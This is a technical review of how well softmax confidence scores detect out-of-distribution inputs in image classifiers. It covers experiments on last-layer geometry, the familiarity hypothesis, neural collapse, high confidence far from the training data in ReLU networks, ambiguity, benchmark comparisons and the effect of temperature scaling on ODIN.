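To test this, Pearce and colleagues trained a LeNet on three of the MNIST digits and used pictures of clothing from Fashion MNIST as novel inputs. In one version they trained the whole network as usual. In the others they fixed the weight vectors of the last layer in a chosen arrangement before training and let only the earlier layers learn. One of these arrangements was evenly spread and three were deliberately uneven. The figures are averages over three runs:

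| Last-layer weights | Accuracy | Loss on the digits | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained as usual | 99.5% | 0.011 | 0.986 |
| Fixed, evenly spread | 99.6% | 0.014 | 0.989 |
| Fixed, "sandwich" | 99.5% | 0.360 | 0.716 |
| Fixed, "stack" | 99.3% | 0.276 | 0.695 |
| Fixed, "lopsided" | 99.2% | 0.079 | 0.736 |

All five networks classified the digits almost perfectly, but the uneven arrangements lowered the AUROC from about 0.99 to about 0.70. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't make the score useful for detection. The uneven networks also had a much higher loss, which explains why ordinary training doesn't produce such arrangements. Because the experimenters set the arrangement directly, the result is good evidence that it can cause a large difference in detection. But the experiment used very small networks, three digits and novel inputs that look nothing like digits, so the size of the effect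 may not carry over to larger tasks.

### Why novel inputs produce weak or unusual features

An evenly arranged last layer gives novel inputs lower scores only if the earlier layers place those inputs near the boundaries. Pearce and colleagues also trained a shallow network on inputs with only a few dimensions. Its last layer looked well arranged too, but novel points far from the training data landed where the score was high.

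They argue that deep networks tend to do this because training turns them into filters. A convolutional layer compares small patches of its input with learned patterns and responds most strongly where they match. Over many layers, the network keeps what helps to tell the trained classes apart and discards much of the rest. A truck has no muzzle or fur, so most features in the cat, dog and horse classifier should be weak. If a few respond anyway, they probably won't do so in the combination that a real dog produces. Weak features make h shorter, and unusual combinations reduce the largest cosine. Pearce and colleagues found both tendencies in 18-layer convolutional networks (ResNet18) when they compared familiar inputs with novel ones from other datasets.

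They also searched for the random images that a digit classifier scores highest. They shrank the MNIST digits to 9 by 9 pixels, made every pixel black or white, and trained a convolutional network on the result. They then drew 2²⁷ (about 134 million) of the 2⁸¹ possible images at random and looked at the five that scored highest for each digit. These images were noisy, but all contained features resembling the digits.

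This supports the idea of a filter, since a network that extrapolated arbitrarily could have given its top scores to shapeless noise. But the resemblance was judged by eye, and the test covered only the highest-scoring images. It didn't measure how often random images outscore real digits, as the AUROC would. The sample also included only about one in 18 quadrillion of the possible images. In a separate experiment, Pearce and colleagues found that deeper networks have a stronger filtering effect.

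This account also explains why simple diagrams of softmax confidence can mislead. A typical diagram shows two clusters of points on a plane, with the score rising towards 1 farther from both. A network with two inputs has few features to extract, and most of the distant points are roughly training points multiplied by a large number. Scaling up an input this way lengthens its feature vector and so raises the score, which is the basis of a theorem about high confidence far from the data in ReLU networks. Pixel values have a fixed range, so a novel photo is rarely a scaled-up version of a familiar one.

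### What keeps the AUROC below 1

Pearce and colleagues then estimated how much each of several failures reduces detection performance. They trained a separate ResNet18 on each of five datasets, using the other four as novel inputs. Their main score was the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. It did slightly better than the top probability, with a mean AUROC of 0.884 against 0.877.

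They considered three reasons why the AUROC might fall short of 1:

- Saturation: the scores of familiar and novel inputs both round to exactly 1 and tie. To measure its cost, they multiplied the logits by 0.1 before computing the entropy and checked how much the AUROC rose.
- Extrapolation and ambiguity: novel inputs land in high-scoring territory, or familiar inputs score low because their classes overlap. For this they replaced the softmax with an estimate of how densely the training data fill each part of the feature space, and counted the further improvement.
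- Overlapping features: a novel input and a familiar one have nearly the same feature vector, so no score computed from those features can separate them. They attributed all of the remaining shortfall to this.

| Trained on | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, density | Lost to extrapolation and ambiguity | Lost to overlapping features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.963 | 0.995 | 3.2 points | 0.5 points |
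| Fashion MNIST | 0.887 | 0.985 | 9.7 points | 1.5 points |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.909 | 0.932 | 2.3 points | 6.8 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.857 | 0.893 | 3.6 points | 10.7 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 0.825 | 2.0 points | 17.5 points |
| Mean | 0.884 | 0.926 | 4.2 points | 7.4 points |

One point is 0.01 AUROC. Saturation did not lower AUROC on any of the five datasets, although it is the dominant cause according to the original table's caption. The original table also lists 0.7 points for overlap on CIFAR-10, but a density AUROC of 0.893 is 10.7 points below 1, and only 10.7 gives the printed mean of 7.4.

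On average, overlapping features reduce detection performance more than extrapolation does, the failure shown in the diagrams. The balance varies a lot between datasets. For the two simplest, MNIST and Fashion MNIST, extrapolation and ambiguity account for most of the lost performance. For CIFAR-100, replacing the softmax with the density estimate recovers only 2 of the roughly 19 lost points.

These shares depend on the density estimate being accurate. Pearce and colleagues used a carefully tuned mixture of K bell-shaped clusters, but if the mixture fits the features poorly, the resulting errors count as overlap. So 7.4 is better read as an upper estimate for overlap, and 4.2 as a lower estimate for the rest.

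With pretrained networks, almost all of the loss disappeared. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained EfficientNet on satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers or bean leaves, again using the other four datasets as novel inputs. The mean AUROC was 0.990 for the softmax score, 0.995 for the entropy and 1.000 for the density estimate. Features learned from a broad set of images probably keep more information that distinguishes one dataset from another. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the architecture and the datasets also changed, and telling a satellite image from a flower is easy.

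Their study left out several harder cases. All the novel inputs came from unrelated datasets, and the classes within each task were mostly easy to tell apart. The experiments also didn't measure calibration.

### The familiarity hypothesis

The familiarity hypothesis, a closely related idea, is that classifiers detect novel inputs by the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. It was proposed for the largest logit, which works as a detection score much as the softmax score does. The cat, dog and horse classifier would flag a truck because it detects no ears or muzzle. The wheels don't count as evidence because the classifier has learned no feature for them.

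In a network trained on six classes of CIFAR-10, images of those classes produced a response above 1 in about 10 features on average, compared with about 6 for images of the other four classes. To test which features matter, the hypothesis's proponents blurred the object in photos from the PASCAL collection and recorded which features weakened. This identified the features that respond to the object itself. They then compared novel photos with the average for familiar ones. In the novel photo with the lowest top logit, missing features of the predicted class accounted for a drop of 6.2 in the logit, while features that respond to an object and count against the class accounted for only 0.13. Across all 857 novel photos, the missing features explained nearly all of the variation in the score.

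The hypothesis also predicts that hiding a familiar object should make it look novel. Blurring the familiar objects while leaving the novel ones sharp lowered the AUROC of the top logit from 0.67 to 0.54. Learning more features should also improve detection. A network trained on 90 classes of CIFAR-100 detected 10 unseen classes with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.76 for a network trained on only 10 of those 90, even though the score used only the logits of the 10 shared classes. This second result has other possible explanations, since the network trained on 90 classes saw nine times as many classes and some of these may have resembled the novel ones.

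The same researchers compared several scores on novel classes from the same dataset as the trained ones. On CIFAR-10, the softmax score and the top logit both had an AUROC of about 0.88, while the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class average, reached only 0.60. By contrast, Pearce and colleagues found that a score based on where the training features lie beat the softmax score on all five datasets. The two methods model the features differently, but the type of novel input probably matters too. An image from another dataset can fall in an empty part of the feature space, while a new animal shares many features with the trained animals. The division into 4.2 and 7.4 points therefore shouldn't be applied to near-OOD inputs.

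If novel inputs get lower softmax scores because they lack familiar features, the scores should stay high when those features are present. For example, a network can give a high "dog" score to a photo of a dog standing next to an unknown machine. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors limited to familiar features will consistently miss anomalies whose novelty lies in features the network doesn't capture. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a similar problem, the "familiarity trap", in which networks tend to mistake new classes for similar-looking trained ones with high confidence.

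### Do more accurate classifiers detect novelty better?

If detection depends on recognising familiar features, networks that classify better should also detect novel inputs better. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) tested this on novel classes in *Open-Set Recognition*. They trained a small convolutional network in three ways on standard image benchmarks, holding out some classes as novel. The correlation between accuracy on the trained classes and AUROC for detecting the novel ones was 0.95.

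That figure probably overstates the link, because it pools easy and hard datasets. Digits are easy to classify and novel digits are easy to detect, so a correlation would appear even if accuracy made no difference within any one dataset. The ImageNet results avoid this problem because every network was trained on the same 1,000 classes. Vaze and colleagues compared networks of many designs on two sets of 1,000 novel classes. The correlation was 0.88 for novel classes closely related to the trained ones and 0.63 for distant ones. Within the ResNet family alone, it was 0.99 and 1.00. A Vision Transformer departed from the trend, but that result is hard to interpret because its pretraining had included some of the supposedly novel classes.

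They also tried to improve detection by improving the classifier. Longer training, stronger image augmentation and label smoothing (training on slightly softened labels) raised the AUROC of the softmax score from 0.677 to 0.901 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.577 to 0.827 on TinyImageNet. On MNIST, where it was already high, it rose from 0.978 to 0.986. This is stronger evidence than the correlation that more accurate classifiers are better at detecting novel inputs, although some of these changes may affect the scores directly and not only through accuracy.

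Replacing the softmax score with the largest logit raised the average over six benchmarks slightly further, from 0.928 to 0.946. Vaze and colleagues attributed this to feature length, much of which the softmax normalises away. The softmax score depends only on differences between logits. A photo with the logits 4, 3 and −7 has strong features of two classes and scores 0.73, while one with the logits 3, −1.5 and −1.5 scores 0.98. The first photo therefore looks more familiar by its largest logit but less familiar by its softmax score. Scores that are sensitive to feature length also did better in later experiments at ImageNet scale.

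Vaze and colleagues used calibration to explain why accuracy and detection go together, but both steps of their argument are weak. Training on unlimited data with a proper scoring rule would produce a perfectly calibrated network, so they expected networks with lower test error to be better calibrated, and better calibrated networks to give novel classes low scores. Calibration on familiar inputs doesn't constrain the scores of novel ones, as the example with 100 familiar and 100 novel inputs showed. Minderer and colleagues also found that within most families, larger networks were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. If the ResNets followed the same pattern, their detection improved while their calibration got worse.

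The familiarity hypothesis is a more plausible explanation. A more accurate network has probably learned features that are more specific to its classes, so fewer of them respond to inputs from other classes. The hypothesis also fits the finding that similarity to the trained classes affected detection far more than the number of novel classes did. On ImageNet, AUROC was 5 to 6 points lower for closely related novel classes than for distant ones, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen novel classes lowered it by only about 0.6 points.

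Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because in the experiment with fixed weights, five networks with almost the same accuracy had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.99.

### Neural collapse

The evenly spread arrangement is also part of neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020 and researchers have since used to study OOD detection. Neural collapse appears when training continues long after the network classifies its training data perfectly. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) lists the usual criteria: the features of each class shrink towards a single point, the class averages spread as far apart as possible, and the weight vectors line up with those averages. The classifier also ends up choosing the class whose average is nearest to the input's features.

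These properties closely match the arrangement that Pearce and colleagues derived from the training loss. Complete collapse takes prolonged training, but *MahaVar* (2026) reports that the same trends appear earlier, across many architectures and tasks. Neural collapse could therefore help explain why ordinary networks detect novel inputs. If so, pushing a network closer to collapse should improve detection.

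Some recent work supports this. *Controlling Neural Collapse* reports that stronger collapse improves OOD detection but makes the features generalise less well to new datasets, while weaker collapse does the reverse. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that collapse makes the feature vectors of familiar inputs similar in length across classes, which would make an unusually short vector easier to notice. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace*, the NCI detector scores an input by how well its features align with the predicted class's weights and by the length of its feature vector. These are nearly the same two quantities as in the simplified formula, but NCI doesn't pass them through a softmax.

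Other papers suggest that feature collapse can hurt OOD detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, a training penalty that forces each class into a compact cluster, harms OOD detection. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that collapse helps classification by concentrating the features in a few directions, but makes the network insensitive to simple geometric differences. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) identifies two kinds of feature collapse in networks trained with LogitNorm, an earlier method that normalises the logits during training, and treats both as defects to overcome.

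Researchers disagree about what Haas and colleagues (2022) showed by rescaling networks' feature vectors to a fixed length. *Don't Collapse Your Features* cites their work as showing that this rescaling causes early collapse and improves detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* cites it as showing that nearly collapsed features harm detection and that rescaling partly reverses this harm.

Part of the disagreement may arise because neural collapse both spreads the classes evenly and shrinks each class towards a point, and these two changes could affect detection differently. In the experiment with fixed weights, the even spread helped. CenterLoss acts on the shrinking, which makes familiar inputs easier to recognise as a group but also removes differences between inputs that are unnecessary for classification. If it removes the features that separate dogs from wolves, a wolf will fall in the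 dog cluster and get a dog's score. This kind of feature overlap accounted for most of the lost AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The recent studies test this explanation of the softmax score only indirectly, because many of them evaluate detectors that measure distances or lengths in feature space. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) shows how one could test it more directly, by measuring the shrinking of the classes separately from the lengths and angles of the weight vectors. It uses these measurements to interpret a comparison of detection methods. Collapse also describes only where a network places familiar inputs, so two networks can arrange their training classes identically and still place a photo of a wolf in different parts of the feature space.

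## When does the softmax score fail to detect novel inputs?

The softmax score can't detect novel inputs that score as high as familiar ones. Sometimes the novel inputs score too high, and in ReLU networks this always happens far enough from the training data. Other times familiar inputs rightly score low because they fit more than one class.

### Why scores approach 1 far from the training data

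*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings its softmax score as close to 1 as one likes. The theorem applies to networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. These networks may also contain convolutions, residual connections and pooling, so the theorem covers ordinary ResNets.

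Each ReLU unit is either on or off. While none of them switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The switching points divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions, each with its own linear function. Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, which moves it outwards along a straight line. The line can't return to a convex region it has left, and there are only finitely many regions, so it eventually stays in one. There the logit of class k is

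$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for the region. If class m has the largest $v_k \cdot x$, then for large α

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq m} \exp\left(-\alpha\,(v_m - v_k)\cdot x + a_k - a_m\right)}$$

Every $(v_m - v_k)\cdot x$ is positive, so the exponentials shrink to zero and the score approaches 1. The proof requires that no two classes have the same v in the region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a trained network. The proof also excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the largest $v_k \cdot x$.

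Suppose the logits in the last region are 0.3α + 1 for cat, 0.1α + 2 for dog and 0 for horse. At α = 1 the network predicts "dog" with a score of 0.64, and at α = 10 it predicts "cat" with a score of 0.72. The score for "cat" rises to 0.993 at α = 30 and is within 0.00000001 of 1 at α = 100.

Temperature scaling can't prevent this. Dividing the logits by T makes the score rise more slowly, but its limit is still 1. Good calibration on familiar inputs doesn't prevent it either, because the proof doesn't depend on calibration.

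The softmax contributes to the problem because it has no outcome for "none of these". *SLOVA* (Wójcik, Grela and colleagues, 2022) instead gives each class its own yes-or-no probability. Its confidence in a class is that class's probability multiplied by the probabilities that the other classes are wrong. If cat, dog and horse all have a probability of 0.1, the confidence in each is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.08, whereas the top softmax score among three classes is always at least one third. Far from the data, this confidence approaches 1 only if exactly one class's logit keeps rising. If there were ten classes and each logit was equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, that would happen in about 1% of directions.

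### Can ordinary images trigger the problem?

Pixel values have a fixed range, usually scaled to between 0 and 1, so multiplying an image by an arbitrarily large number doesn't produce a valid image. Hein and colleagues acknowledged that the theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images, but they also showed that valid images can get very high scores without justification.

In one experiment, researchers multiplied each of a set of random-noise images by the smallest number that raised its softmax score to 99.9%. For normally trained networks, the median multiplier was 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10, 9.9 on CIFAR-100 and 28.1 on SVHN. After the researchers clipped the pixel values to the valid range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still scored above 95%. These images are strange, because a multiplier of 8.1 leaves about 88% of the pixel values at the maximum.

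In another test they altered noise images by up to 0.3 per pixel value, searching for changes that raised the score. The results for a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, whose own test images had a mean score of 0.95, show how much the search matters:

| Inputs | Mean score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.80 | 0.850 | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photos | 0.76 | 0.856 | 71.5% |
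| Noise | 0.83 | 0.827 | 81.8% |
| Noise altered to raise the score | 1.00 | 0.035 | 100% |

The altered noise scored higher than the familiar photos in more than 96% of pairs, while the unaltered inputs scored lower than familiar ones on average. Limits on pixel values therefore protect the softmax score reasonably well when nobody has chosen the images to fool the network, but they don't protect it against an attacker.

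Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low scores to noise, including noise altered in this way. For the CIFAR-10 network, this raised the AUROC from 0.035 to 0.999 on altered noise and from 0.850 to 0.981 on house numbers. The AUROC stayed at about 0.85 on CIFAR-100 photos, so the training did not help the network detect novel photos that resemble familiar ones.

### Familiar inputs that fit two classes

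Suppose a photo is so blurred that it is equally likely to show a cat or a dog. A calibrated classifier should score it 0.5. If a photo of a truck also scores 0.5, a detector can't tell from the score alone which photo is novel.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch et al., 2021) explains this as a confusion between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the inputs, and more training data doesn't reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, so adding similar inputs to the training set reduces it. The blurred photo's aleatoric uncertainty and the truck's epistemic uncertainty can both lower the softmax score.

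To test this, they blended pairs of MNIST digits inside a generative model to make images that could plausibly be read as either of two numbers. They trained three networks on an equal mix of these and ordinary digits. The novel inputs were pictures of clothing from Fashion MNIST, and the detection score was the entropy of the softmax probabilities.

| Network | ECE | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density |
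|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 2.22% | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 2.11% | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with a constraint on its weights | 2.34% | 0.830 | 0.999 |

All three networks were well calibrated, but their softmax entropy detected clothing with an AUROC of only about 0.84. Hein and colleagues had measured 0.97 for the softmax score on the same clothing dataset when the familiar inputs were ordinary digits. AUROC is an average over familiar inputs, so if the ordinary half of the mixture also reached 0.97, the ambiguous half must have been at about 0.71. The density estimate in the last column, which is like that of Pearce and colleagues, shows that the best network's features did separate digits from clothing, but the softmax discarded that information.

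Better calibration can't solve the ambiguity problem. Suppose 80% of familiar photos are clear, and the network scores them 0.95 and classifies 95% of them correctly. The other 20% are blurred, and it scores them 0.5 and classifies half of them correctly. The ECE is zero. If every novel photo scores 0.6, the AUROC is 0.8 and FPR95 is 100%. The network could rank the blurred photos above the novel ones by scoring them 0.7, but it would be overconfident. It could also score the novel photos below 0.5, but calibration on familiar inputs doesn't require this. If a familiar photo fits all three classes equally well, its calibrated score is one third, the lowest possible with three classes, so no novel photo can score lower.

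This confusion causes practical problems when people use low scores to choose which images to label next. Mukhoti and colleagues tried this with a pool containing 60 ambiguous digits for every ordinary one. Choosing by softmax entropy never raised the network's accuracy above about 50%, while choosing by feature density raised it to 70% with 240 labelled images.

A novel input's score can also vary between networks trained on the same data. Suppose one network classifies a truck as a cat with a score of 0.99, and another classifies it as a dog with 0.99. Their average prediction is split between cat and dog, as it would be for the blurred photo, but each network is confident. Mukhoti and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the networks in an ensemble disagree more about one input than another, and their average predictions for the two inputs are about equally uncertain, at least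 one network must be more confident about the input that causes more disagreement.

Standard benchmarks partly hide the ambiguity problem. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are curated and contain few ambiguous images, so a low score is better evidence of novelty there than in practice. Many ImageNet photos, however, show objects from several classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) used human annotations to select these photos and compared their scores with those of novel photos. The scores separated the two groups poorly, with an AUROC of around 0.6.

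### How does the softmax score compare on recent benchmarks?

The softmax score is still competitive on near-OOD inputs but is clearly behind the best detectors on far-OOD inputs. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a common reference for such comparisons, evaluated nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) lists the benchmark's near-OOD sets as SSB-hard and NINCO, and its far-OOD sets as iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The benchmark also has a separate set of novel images for choosing a detector's settings, which makes the comparison fairer because the softmax score has no settings to tune on the test images.

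Li and colleagues measured FPR95 for 14 ImageNet classifiers. ImageNet-OOD, their near-OOD set, contains photos from a larger version of ImageNet whose classes don't overlap with the 1,000 trained ones. Each cell gives FPR95 for the softmax score, then for the largest logit:

| Network | ImageNet-OOD (near) | iNaturalist (far) | Textures (far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83%, 85% | 74%, 73% | 71%, 57% |
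| ResNet-50 | 77%, 80% | 70%, 70% | 66%, 54% |
| ViT-S/16 | 80%, 80% | 73%, 68% | 67%, 58% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 70%, 71% | 63%, 62% | 55%, 47% |

The largest logit is much better than the softmax score on Textures but no better on ImageNet-OOD. Across all 14 networks and three datasets, the softmax score accepted 66.5% of the novel images on average. With the largest network, a Vision Transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, it did better but still accepted 56% of ImageNet-OOD. Using the largest logit instead reduced this to 45%, so the largest logit may help on near-OOD inputs for the strongest networks.

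This fits the finding of Li, Sha and colleagues that specialised scores help mainly on far-OOD inputs. An older comparison on a single CIFAR-100 network shows that such scores can even make near-OOD detection worse. When Mukhoti and colleagues replaced softmax entropy with feature density, the AUROC rose from 0.774 to 0.875 on house numbers but fell from 0.815 to 0.781 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small everyday photographs.

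No detector in these comparisons is best everywhere. Li and colleagues also tested ViM, which combines features with logits, and found that it didn't consistently beat the softmax score or the Mahalanobis distance. ImageNet-O is a harder test, made up of novel photos chosen because they fool classifiers. Mukhoti and colleagues used it to test three networks with ECEs between 1.2% and 2.6%. The networks' softmax entropy had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.51, no better than guessing. ImageNet-O is a worst case, but the result shows that good calibration doesn't guarantee that softmax scores can detect novel inputs.

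### Is uncertainty about the label the wrong quantity?

Li and colleagues argue that small changes to the score won't fix these failures. A softmax classifier estimates which trained class an input belongs to, assuming it belongs to one of them. Li and colleagues call doubt about which class is correct "label uncertainty" and distinguish it from doubt about whether the input comes from the training distribution. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is novel depends on how common such an input is among novel inputs compared with familiar ones, and the class probabilities don't contain that ratio.

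Label uncertainty can be high for familiar inputs and low for novel ones. ImageNet photos that show several objects are familiar but have high label uncertainty. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks, then showed it photos of dogs. It classified many of the dogs as trucks, with scores that overlapped almost entirely with those of real trucks. The network had learned only the features that separate cars from trucks, and nothing in its training required those features to differ for dogs. A much larger network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, gave striped textures scores that were indistinguishable from those of familiar photos.

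Li and colleagues also considered several proposed remedies, including measuring epistemic uncertainty with Bayesian methods or ensembles. They argue that with unlimited familiar data, a Bayesian model would become certain of its parameters and its epistemic uncertainty would vanish, although novel inputs would still exist. In their experiment, which put a Bayesian last layer on fixed features, detection got worse as the training set grew. This argument is weaker for more flexible models. Unlimited photos of cats and dogs may not determine how such a model should respond to trucks, so it could remain uncertain about them.

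Another remedy is to train an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as novel, because they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to keyboards and porcupines.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the features contain the information needed for detection. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD photos, which a real detector could not do because it wouldn't have the novel photos. Even with the largest network, this classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 below 1. They call this shortfall irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might separate some of the remaining photos. The best ordinary detector scored well below the linear classifier, so it failed to use some of the information in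 the features. Pearce and colleagues similarly found that overlapping features explain only part of the lost AUROC.

### How strong is the objection?

Label uncertainty is different from novelty, but it can still be useful evidence of it. The softmax score's average AUROC in the 2026 comparison with ReAct was 0.82, far above the 0.5 expected from an unrelated quantity. Li and colleagues' figures look worse partly because they emphasise FPR95, which depends on the lowest-scoring familiar photos. Many of those photos are probably ambiguous or misclassified, so ambiguity can produce a poor FPR95 even when the AUROC is good, as with the CIFAR-10 network and the house numbers above.

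The objection also applies to any detector built without information about the novel inputs. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and novel inputs come from the same curve centred on 2. A detector that uses the exact density of the familiar numbers and flags those with low density has an AUROC of 0.86, while one that flags large numbers reaches 0.92. If the novel numbers were centred on −2 instead, the first detector would still get 0.86, but the second would get only 0.08. Which detector is better depends on where the novel numbers lie, and that can't be learned from the familiar data. So the argument is a good reason not to expect a universal detector, but it doesn't show that the softmax score is a worse choice than its rivals.

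Some of the evidence also depends on what counts as a failure. One of Li and colleagues' tests used a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the FPR95 threshold, it accepted 96% of the sentence pairs in SNLI, a dataset drawn from image captions. But SNLI has the same task and the same three answers, so this is covariate shift and the model may well answer correctly. Accepting such inputs is a failure only if the aim is to flag every change in the data. *OpenOOD v1.5* includes a "full-spectrum" setting that accounts for accuracy under covariate shift as well as detection.

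Label uncertainty is useful to a user who wants to know whether an answer is right. That user would want to reject both the blurred photo and the truck, and an evaluation that counts wrong answers and novel inputs together would reward rejecting both. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, call the softmax score a strong baseline for misclassification detection.

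Finally, better networks reduce the problem, as Li and colleagues accept. Among 54 ImageNet classifiers, the more accurate ones generally had a higher AUROC, although the relationship was weaker above about 75% accuracy. Extensive pretraining also helped, probably because it teaches the network features that the trained classes alone don't require. The largest improvements on ImageNet-OOD are weaker evidence, because those networks were pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet that supplied the novel photos, so the photos weren't really new to them.

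## What does temperature scaling do to calibration and to detection?

Temperature scaling usually improves calibration, but it can make novel inputs either easier or harder to detect. With three or more classes, changing the temperature can reverse which of two inputs has the higher softmax score. The temperature that works best for detection can be hundreds of times higher than the one that gives the best probabilities.

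### Why the order can change only with three or more classes

With two classes, the softmax score depends only on the gap Δ between the larger and the smaller logit:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\Delta/T)}$$

A larger gap gives a higher score at every temperature. If one photo has a gap of 3 and another a gap of 2, the first scores higher whether T is 0.1 or 1,000. Changing the temperature therefore doesn't change how the photos rank, so AUROC and FPR95 stay the same.

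*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports the effect of temperature scaling on a network that sorts pixels into two classes. The AUROC of the network's uncertainty estimates stayed at 0.722, and the ECE rose slightly, from 0.035 to 0.043. A fitted temperature therefore doesn't always improve calibration when the network is already well calibrated.

With K classes, the score depends on K−1 gaps. Write $\Delta_k$ for the amount by which the top logit exceeds the logit of class k:

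$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq \text{top}} \exp(-\Delta_k/T)}$$

Suppose the cat, dog and horse classifier gives photo A the logits 10, 8 and 8, and photo B the logits 10, 9 and 0. It predicts "cat" for both, but their order depends on the temperature:

| T | Photo A (10, 8, 8) | Photo B (10, 9, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.965 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 0.787 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.576 | 0.620 |
| 10 | 0.379 | 0.440 |
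| 1,000 | 0.3338 | 0.3346 |

At T = 1, photo B scores lower than photo A because "dog" is so close behind "cat" in B. The exponentials of B's two gaps are 0.368 and 0.00005, which add up to more than A's 0.135 and 0.135. At T = 2, B's exponentials become 0.607 and 0.007 and A's become 0.368 and 0.368, so A now has the larger sum and the lower score. The order of their scores reverses at a temperature of about 1.45.

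Raising T from 1 to 2 corrects the order of this pair if A is the novel photo, but makes it wrong if B is. Temperature scaling can therefore raise or lower AUROC, and you cannot tell which from the familiar images used to fit T.

### What the score measures at a very high temperature

At low temperatures, the smallest gap dominates the sum, so the score ranks inputs almost entirely by how far the top logit is ahead of the second. At high temperatures, all the gaps count about equally. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) derived the high-temperature result in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* to explain their detector, ODIN, which often uses a temperature of 1,000.

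When T is much larger than the gaps, each $\Delta_k/T$ is small, and exp(−x) is close to 1 − x + x²/2 for small x. Substituting this into the sum gives

$$\text{score} \approx \frac{1}{K - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k} \Delta_k + \frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{k} \Delta_k^2}$$

Now write $U_1$ for the average of the K−1 gaps and $U_2$ for the average of their squares. The formula becomes

$$\text{score} \approx \frac{1}{K - \frac{K-1}{T}\left(U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T}\right)}$$

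The score ranks inputs by $U_1 - U_2/(2T)$. Photo A's gaps of 2 and 2 give $U_1 = 2$ and $U_2 = 4$. Photo B's gaps of 1 and 10 give $U_1 = 5.5$ and $U_2 = 50.5$. At T = 1,000, this expression is 1.998 for A and 5.475 for B, so the squared gaps hardly matter, and raising T further changes almost nothing. Liang and colleagues proved that the detection error approaches a constant as T grows, and in their experiments the improvement levelled off above about T = 100.

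The average gap helps detection only if it is larger for familiar inputs, which has to be measured. Liang and colleagues found that it was larger for CIFAR-10 test images than for novel images, and that among images with the same average gap, the familiar ones tended to have larger squared gaps. For example, a dog photo had a "cat" logit close to its "dog" logit but much lower logits for vehicles, while a novel photo had one large logit and nine others close together. Larger squared gaps lower the score, which penalizes familiar images, and a high temperature removes this penalty.

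Photo B has the same pattern as the dog photo, and photo A resembles the novel one. The softmax score at T = 1 ranks them in the wrong order.

The expansion explains well why T = 100 and T = 1,000 give similar results, but it explains less reliably what goes wrong at T = 1, where the gaps are too large for the approximation. At T = 2 it already gives 1 for photo A and −7.1 for photo B, which is the wrong order. The exact formula explains the problem more simply. At T = 1 the score barely depends on how far the top logit is above the logits of classes with near-zero probability, and that distance helps to identify familiar images.

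### ODIN's results, and how much came from temperature

ODIN adds a second step, input perturbation. It computes how the logarithm of the score S would respond to a small change in each pixel value, then moves every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log S(x; T)\right)$$

ODIN then runs the altered image through the network and applies the threshold to the new score. To a first approximation, the log score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Liang and colleagues found that familiar images tended to have larger gradients than novel images with the same score, so the perturbation raised their scores more. ODIN strengthens the network's existing answer using the same gradient that an adversarial attack uses to make a network answer wrongly.

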